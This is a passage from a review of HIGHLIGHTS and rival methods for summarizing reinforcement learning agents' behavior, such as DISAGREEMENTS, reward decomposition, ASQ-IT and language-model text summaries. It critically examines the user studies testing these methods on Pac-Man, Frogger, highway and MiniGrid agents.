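The 2018 agents all pursued the same goal with different amounts of training, whereas Huber and colleagues trained three Atari agents for the same number of steps but with different rewards. A regular agent learned from the game score, a "power pill" agent earned rewards only for eating power pellets, and a "fear-ghosts" agent learned from the score with a penalty of 100 whenever a ghost caught it. The clips came from the revised HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with the second-best gap, so the study extends the 2018 idea but does not repeat the original procedure.

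Huber and colleagues divided Mechanical Turk participants (134 according to the 2020 preprint, 133 according to the journal version) into four groups. Two groups watched HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries, and two watched clips drawn at random from the agents' play. One group of each kind also saw saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced the agent's decision. The maps appeared as green highlighting on the video. A program produced them by tracing the network's output back through its layers to the pixels that had contributed to it.

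Participants first studied the agents one at a time. They described each agent's strategy and selected up to three objects that mattered most to it from a list of six: Pac-Man, power pellets, ordinary pellets, ghosts, edible ghosts and cherries. Two of the researchers had set the scoring in advance. For the power pill agent, power pellets and Pac-Man each earned a point, and any other choice lost a point. Participants then compared the agents in pairs, as in 2018, and chose the one they wanted to play for them.

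| Average result | Random clips | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | Random clips with saliency maps | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with saliency maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices of agent, out of 3 | 1.63 | 2.1 | 1.95 | 2.13 |
| Score for identifying important objects, all three agents | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.73 | 2.55 |

Guessing would give an average of 1.5 correct choices of agent out of 3. People shown random clips alone did barely better, and their 95% confidence interval (1.34 to 1.91) includes 1.5. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV raised the average to 2.1, a significant improvement (p = 0.014), though people still chose the wrong agent nearly a third of the time.

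When both groups had saliency maps, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV no longer had a significant advantage over random clips (p = 0.18). The HIGHLIGHTS-DIV average hardly changed, but the average with random clips rose from 1.63 to 1.95, just short of significance (p = 0.062). The maps may have partly made up for uninformative clips, or the groups may have differed by chance.

The gain was larger when participants had to identify what mattered to an agent. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV led by 2.5 to 1.5 without saliency maps and by 2.55 to 0.73 with them. A plausible reason is that an agent's Q-values reflect its rewards, so states where those values differ widely between actions are likely to occur near the things it has learned to seek or avoid. A summary of the power pill agent should therefore contain power pellets. Consistent with this, viewers of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV named the agents' particular goals more often, both in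 their selections and in their written descriptions. They were also more satisfied with the videos in this task, though not significantly so when they compared agents.

The p-values in the study appear to come from one-sided tests, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. For example, Huber and colleagues report p = 0.965 for the benefit of saliency maps with random clips in the object task, where the average fell by half. A two-sided test would roughly double the small p-values. The main results would remain significant, with 0.014 becoming about 0.028, but one of the two significant differences in satisfaction would not.

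Saliency maps added little, and none of their effects was significant. The most promising effect was on the written descriptions of strategy, where participants who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with maps scored 2.13, against 1.50 without them (p = 0.088), mainly because more of them noticed that the agents relied on the area around Pac-Man. Most participants with maps never mentioned them when justifying their answers, and some found the green areas hard to follow in a moving video. In pilot studies, some participants thought widely scattered highlights meant that an agent was thorough, when it had not yet learned what was important.

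People with training in AI may get more from the maps. Among participants who had taken an AI course or done research in the field, those who saw maps compared agents better than those who didn't, but there were only four or five such participants in each group. Towers and colleagues tested a different kind of saliency map on still images and found that 22.5% of answers were correct, slightly below chance. The moving picture was therefore probably not the only problem in the earlier study.

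Huber and colleagues also measured confidence and found little difference between the groups. Participants who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries without maps were slightly more confident when analyzing single agents, and they also gave the most answers without a proper justification in that task. Huber and colleagues treat the second finding as an observation to follow up, since it did not recur when participants compared agents.

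### How far the Pac-Man results reach

The two studies together tested six agents in two versions of one game. The game's rules take minutes to learn and its dangers are easy to recognize, whereas a viewer without medical training might not understand a clip of an agent that recommends treatment. The participants were crowd workers with a few cents at stake on each answer. An engineer deciding whether to release a system would know more and have more time, and might already have better ways to examine it.

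The agents in the 2018 study were also better than the ones that should worry a user most. Even the weakest scored about nine times as much as Torrey and Taylor's random player. The experiments therefore barely tested cases where an agent has not learned that a situation is dangerous and its Q-values don't reveal this. Choosing the better of two agents also doesn't show that a viewer can predict where either will fail.

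First and Random are reasonable baselines but easy to beat. Neither study compared HIGHLIGHTS with clips chosen by a human expert or with watching several complete games. The results show that its clips were more useful than the same number of arbitrary ones, but not how much a viewer loses by watching a summary instead of the full recordings.

Ofra Amir co-wrote both studies, so the second is not an independent replication. She and Huber also co-wrote a later Pac-Man survey, in which Septon and colleagues combined the summaries with a breakdown of the agent's expected rewards. Shared authorship does not make the results wrong, and Huber and colleagues published their code, videos and several results that went against their own predictions. Testing explanations on people was also unusual in this field. Towers and colleagues cite a review that found user studies in only 16 of 74 papers on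 explaining reinforcement learning. But in these studies the same researchers helped to design the method, train the agents and decide what counted as a right answer, and a team with no stake in HIGHLIGHTS might have chosen harder agents or stronger competitors.

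## Rivals, combinations and use as a baseline, 2018 to 2026

In the same year, Sandy Huang and colleagues published *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*. They also picked out states where an agent strongly prefers certain actions, but they did so to test whether seeing these states leads people to trust an agent to the right degree. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020) describe the test in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. Participants saw the critical states of two agents that played the video game Pong, one of which had trained for much longer. They then said whether they trusted each agent and whether they would take over from it in a series of other states. Their trust was appropriate to how well the agents played.

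### Other criteria for choosing clips

Sequeira and Gervasio, of SRI International, adopted the HIGHLIGHTS approach to making clips but objected to choosing them by differences in Q-values alone. Their program also counts how often the agent visits each state, what it does there and what happens next. It uses these counts to find very common or very rare states, states where the agent's choice of action is uncertain, and sequences that lead from a difficulty to a goal.

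They tested the criteria on video game agents with different goals and different limits on what they could perceive. Viewers who saw only an agent's good moments or only its bad ones formed wrong expectations of its performance. A mixture of frequently and rarely visited states gave them a more accurate idea of its general ability. A HIGHLIGHTS summary could also create wrong expectations if its five clips all showed narrow escapes or all showed deaths.

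Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, had a different objection. HIGHLIGHTS selects states by a rule of thumb, without any model of what viewers will conclude from them about the rest of the agent's behavior. Lage and colleagues, who included Ofra Amir, instead looked for the examples from which a viewer could best reconstruct the whole policy:

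$$\max_{T \subseteq \mathcal{D}} \rho\bigl(\hat{\pi}(T, M),\, \pi^*\bigr) \quad \text{subject to } |T| = k$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ contains all the agent's states, each paired with the action it takes there, and $T$ is a summary of $k$ of these pairs. $M$ is a model of how a person generalizes from examples, $\hat{\pi}(T,M)$ is the policy that such a person would infer from $T$, and $\rho$ measures how similar that policy is to the true policy $\pi^*$.

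The result depends on $M$, and they tried two candidates. Under imitation learning, the viewer expects the agent to do what it did in the most similar example. Under inverse reinforcement learning, the viewer infers the agent's goal and then predicts how it would pursue that goal. In computer simulations, summaries generally worked best when the same model was used to choose the examples and reconstruct the policy.

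Lage and colleagues then asked 147 people to study a summary and predict nine more of the agent's actions. Some saw an agent that could switch two drugs on or off for a simulated HIV patient, and others saw one that moved across a grid of colored tiles.

| Result | HIV treatment | Colored grid |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with a summary based on imitation | 45% | 38% |
| Accuracy with a summary based on inferred rewards | 33% | 37% |
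| Accuracy from guessing | 25% | 20% |
| Participants who described imitating similar examples | 78% | 15% |
| Participants who described inferring the agent's goal | One person | 27% |

The difference in accuracy was significant only for HIV treatment, where most people compared a patient's blood tests with those in the examples. On the grid, participants who described inferring a goal were right 66% of the time, compared with 27% for those who described imitation. However, the researchers did not assign participants to either approach, so those who understood the task better may have been more likely to look for a goal.

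The study is evidence that no single set of examples suits every viewer and task. It doesn't show that reconstruction works better than HIGHLIGHTS, because no participant saw a HIGHLIGHTS summary. Lage and colleagues also chose summaries and test states on which their two computer models gave clearly different results, which made a difference between the human groups easier to find. They suggested combining their approach with choosing important states.

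### Showing where two agents disagree

HIGHLIGHTS summarizes each agent separately, even when the viewer has to choose between two. Amitai and Amir argue that this can hide the differences that matter. Two competent agents may rate the same states as important and act identically in them, so their summaries look alike even if the agents behave differently elsewhere. If the summaries show different situations, the viewer can't see what the other agent would have done in them.

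The DISAGREEMENTS algorithm runs one agent as the leader and checks at every step which action the other would take. When the actions differ, it lets the second agent follow its own policy for a few steps and records the result. It then returns the second agent to the point of disagreement and continues with the leader. Afterwards the agents swap roles, because the leader determines which parts of the game they reach.

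The program ranks each disagreement by how far apart in value the two agents end up:

$$\mathrm{Im} = \bigl|V(s^{L}_{+h}) - V(s^{D}_{+h})\bigr|$$

The two states are the ones the leader and the other agent reach after $h$ steps, and $V$ is the sum of both agents' rescaled estimates of a state's value. For example, the agents might rate the leader's final state at 0.8 and 0.7 and the other final state at 0.3 and 0.2. The totals are 1.5 and 0.5, so the importance is 1. If both agents reach the same state, the importance is 0, however strongly they disagreed about the route.

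Amitai and Amir tested the method on 74 people with three agents that played Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. The expert averaged 110,000 points, an agent that perceived cars less well averaged 55,000, and one with half the training averaged 50,000. Participants who saw DISAGREEMENTS summaries identified the better player significantly more often in all three pairs. (For the two pairs that included the expert, the paper prints p-values of $1.6^{-5}$ and $1.7^{-5}$, presumably meaning $1.6 \times 10^{-5}$ and $1.7 \times 10^{-5}$. As printed, they would equal about 0.10 and 0.07.)

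People who saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries struggled to compare the agents, even though the expert scored about twice as much as its rivals. Many described the expert as indecisive, which Amitai and Amir attribute to one clip in which the frog leaps back and forth between logs. A single clip could sway the comparison, as in the 2018 Pac-Man study.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the choice of clips from the effect of how they were presented. HIGHLIGHTS participants watched a separate video of each agent, while DISAGREEMENTS participants saw both agents together on screen. DISAGREEMENTS participants also received two five-clip summaries for each pair, one with each agent as leader, so they saw each agent in ten clips instead of five. Some of the gain may come from the extra footage or from seeing the agents side by side.

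A second experiment asked 45 people about the preferences of two pairs of agents that drove on a simulated highway, such as which agent in a pair put more weight on keeping its distance. DISAGREEMENTS did significantly better than HIGHLIGHTS for one pair (p = 0.014), mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one agent happened to show it only in the bottom lane. On one question about the other pair, DISAGREEMENTS did worse, though not significantly. Participants had no clear overall preference between the two methods, and neither experiment found a significant difference in confidence or satisfaction.

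These results support using DISAGREEMENTS to choose the better of two competent agents, but give much weaker support for using it to understand either agent's goals. DISAGREEMENTS also requires a simulator that can return to an earlier state, whereas HIGHLIGHTS needs only a recording of states and Q-values.

### Reward breakdowns and user queries

A clip shows what an agent does but not which reward it is pursuing. In 2022, Septon and colleagues therefore combined the clips with reward decomposition, which trains the agent to estimate each source of reward separately, so that a Q-value is a sum of parts:

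$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

A driving agent might value moving right at 12, made up of 7 for speed and 5 for keeping to the right-hand lane. It might value staying in its lane at 11, with 10 for speed and 1 for lane position. It moves right, and the breakdown shows that the 4 points gained for lane position outweighed the 3 lost for speed.

In two user studies, on the highway simulator and Atari Pac-Man, reward decomposition and HIGHLIGHTS both helped people judge what the agents prioritized. Reward decomposition was generally more useful, but HIGHLIGHTS helped further when the agents' preferences differed only slightly. Saliency maps had added little to the same kind of clip. Reward decomposition may have worked better because it shows the agent's motive directly, whereas people still have to interpret a highlighted patch of screen. However, it requires a reward that divides into parts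 people understand, and an agent trained to keep those parts separate.

Amitai and colleagues' ASQ-IT finds the clips a user requests by translating menu choices into a formula of temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the car starts in lane 1 and eventually reaches lane 4". It reads through recorded play until it finds the end of a matching sequence, then reads backwards to find the beginning. In a usability test with 40 people, participants without training in logic matched queries to clips or descriptions with about 90% accuracy on four of six questions.

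The ASQ-IT paper then compared ASQ-IT with a fixed set of 40 videos. The paper calls this baseline HIGHLIGHTS, but its methods section specifies HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Thirteen graduate students, eight with ASQ-IT and five with the videos, had to find out what made a simulated car start trying to hit others. The car started doing this when it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen.

Participants watched two example videos of the fault, proposed explanations, and then tested their ideas with the system they had been given. Amitai and colleagues scored answers from 0 to 3. The ASQ-IT group's average rose from 1.0 to 1.88, while the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV group's fell from 2.0 to 1.4. Four of the eight ASQ-IT participants had identified the exact trigger by the end, compared with one of the five HIGHLIGHTS-DIV participants.

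The scoring exaggerates the second group's decline. A participant could earn 2 points at first by including the right trigger among several guesses, but the final answer had to be a single guess, which could score only 3, 1 or 0. With 13 people, the final averages are also too close to establish which system is better for finding faults.

The participants complained that they couldn't request a video that would disprove a hypothesis, and that the clips tended to show the moments just before a crash without the event that triggered it. HIGHLIGHTS picks states where the Q-values of the available actions differ most. These differences are largest when a collision is near, but the cause may come before the clip starts. Longer clips would help, but they wouldn't let a user check what happens when the car is above another one in a different lane. Users of an interactive system like ASQ-IT can check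 this, but they must know what to look for, and only two of the eight ASQ-IT participants guessed the right trigger at first.

### Text summaries by a language model

In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) object that viewers can watch only a few clips and must work out the pattern in them themselves. Their method uses a large language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to find the pattern. A program first describes in words what the agent sees and does at each step, for example that it faces a locked door and moves forward. The language model then receives descriptions of 50 complete games and writes a summary. It does this ten times, and the program converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program keeps the summary whose list is fifth closest to the average list, as a compromise between general statements and specific details.

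Admoni and colleagues tested the summaries in MiniGrid Unlock, where an agent has 70 steps to find a key and open a door. A goal-directed agent with a wide view succeeded in 93% of games, and an agent that saw only a three-by-three area succeeded in 77%. The third agent moved at random and never opened the door.

The 192 participants first watched two minutes of complete games played by one of the two trained agents. They then rated a text summary and a HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video of the same agent. The text summary scored higher on all eight measures, including clarity, completeness and usefulness, and 75.5% of participants thought it was better for understanding the agent's overall behavior.

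The preference is clear, but the procedure probably favored text. Participants had already seen the agent play for two minutes, so they had little to learn from more footage. Two of the eight measures were whether the summary offered insights that were not apparent from the first video and whether participants preferred it to watching that video alone.

The second task tested understanding. Each participant received either text or highlight videos and had to match each summary to one of three 20-second recordings of different agents.

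| Agent to identify | Odds ratio between text and video | p-value for correctness | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | 0.58 | 0.31 | No significant difference |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.41 | No significant difference |
| Short-sighted | 1.39 | 0.39 | Higher with text (p = 0.0008) |

Both methods did better than guessing, but neither was significantly better than the other on any question. The paper doesn't specify which method an odds ratio above 1 favors, but the ratios lie on both sides of 1, so neither method can have led on all three questions. These results don't support the abstract's claim that the text matches or surpasses the videos. They also don't prove that the two are equally good, since the study could have missed a moderate difference. Matching one video to another may also be easier than matching text to a video, which would have favored HIGHLIGHTS-DIV.

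Text made people more confident about the short-sighted agent without making them significantly more accurate. Some participants liked the text because it gave reasons for the agent's actions. But GPT-4 Turbo received only descriptions of the agent's behavior, so the reasons it gave were guesses. One participant thought the text had revealed "strategies and code that the agent is using", although the agent was a trained neural network.

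The published summary of the goal-directed agent contains mistakes. It refers to 70 games, but the program had supplied 50, and 70 was the maximum number of steps in a game. It also suggests that the agent has a limited range of vision and would benefit from a wider one, although this agent had the wide view. A reader who believed that suggestion might confuse the agent with the short-sighted one.

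Admoni and colleagues checked the text against summaries written by six graduate students, who served as experts. The students watched videos of the agents and followed the same instructions as the language model. On average, the generated summaries covered 81% of the experts' points, and the experts accepted 82% of the generated points, with half credit for partial matches. However, the experts judged many of the generated points only after the researchers had shown them to the experts, and it is easier to accept a plausible statement than to arrive at it independently.

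*From Actions to Words*, the final version presented at AAMAS in 2026, reports the same user study and results. It adds two agents in Crafter, a more complex survival game. Their recordings can be too long for the language model to read at once, so the program summarizes parts of them and then summarizes those summaries. With these agents included, both expert measures average 84%. The paper describes them as consistently above 80%, but it reports only 69% coverage for the goal-directed agent. Nobody tested the Crafter summaries on ordinary viewers or compared them with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV.

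Neither version explains where the baseline's Q-values came from. Admoni and colleagues trained the two Unlock agents with PPO (proximal policy optimization), which learns a probability for each action and an estimate of the state's overall value, but not Q-values. The 2025 appendix nevertheless gives the original importance formula, which uses Q-values.

One substitute is to try each action in the simulator and add the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state. Another is to train a separate network to estimate Q-values. A third is to use the action probabilities themselves, but the random agent gives every action the same probability, so all its states would have zero importance and the selection would be arbitrary. These choices could produce quite different videos. The team published its code, but it isn't clear from the papers alone whether participants saw a good version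 of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV.

### Standing in the field

Admoni and colleagues call HIGHLIGHTS-DIV a standard benchmark for explaining reinforcement learning, and its record as a baseline partly supports this. Saulières's survey, published in a journal in October 2026, covers more than 250 works. Policy summaries are the second-largest of its four groups of methods for explaining a policy, after policies that people can read directly. It includes papers only up to 2024, so it doesn't show how clips compare with the newer text summaries. Ofra Amir was the journal's associate editor for the article.

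Ofra Amir co-wrote the DISAGREEMENTS, ASQ-IT and language-model papers, each of which compared a new method with a form of HIGHLIGHTS in a user study. Her group knows how to run the algorithm and reported several results that did not favor its new methods. But the only baseline in each study was the group's own earlier method, and none of the studies tested Sequeira and Gervasio's criteria or a readable decision tree.

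Recent outside work has tested HIGHLIGHTS less directly. In 2025, Clifford and colleagues used its importance formula as a baseline in an evaluation without human viewers. Towers and colleagues used human viewers in their study the same year, but did not include HIGHLIGHTS.
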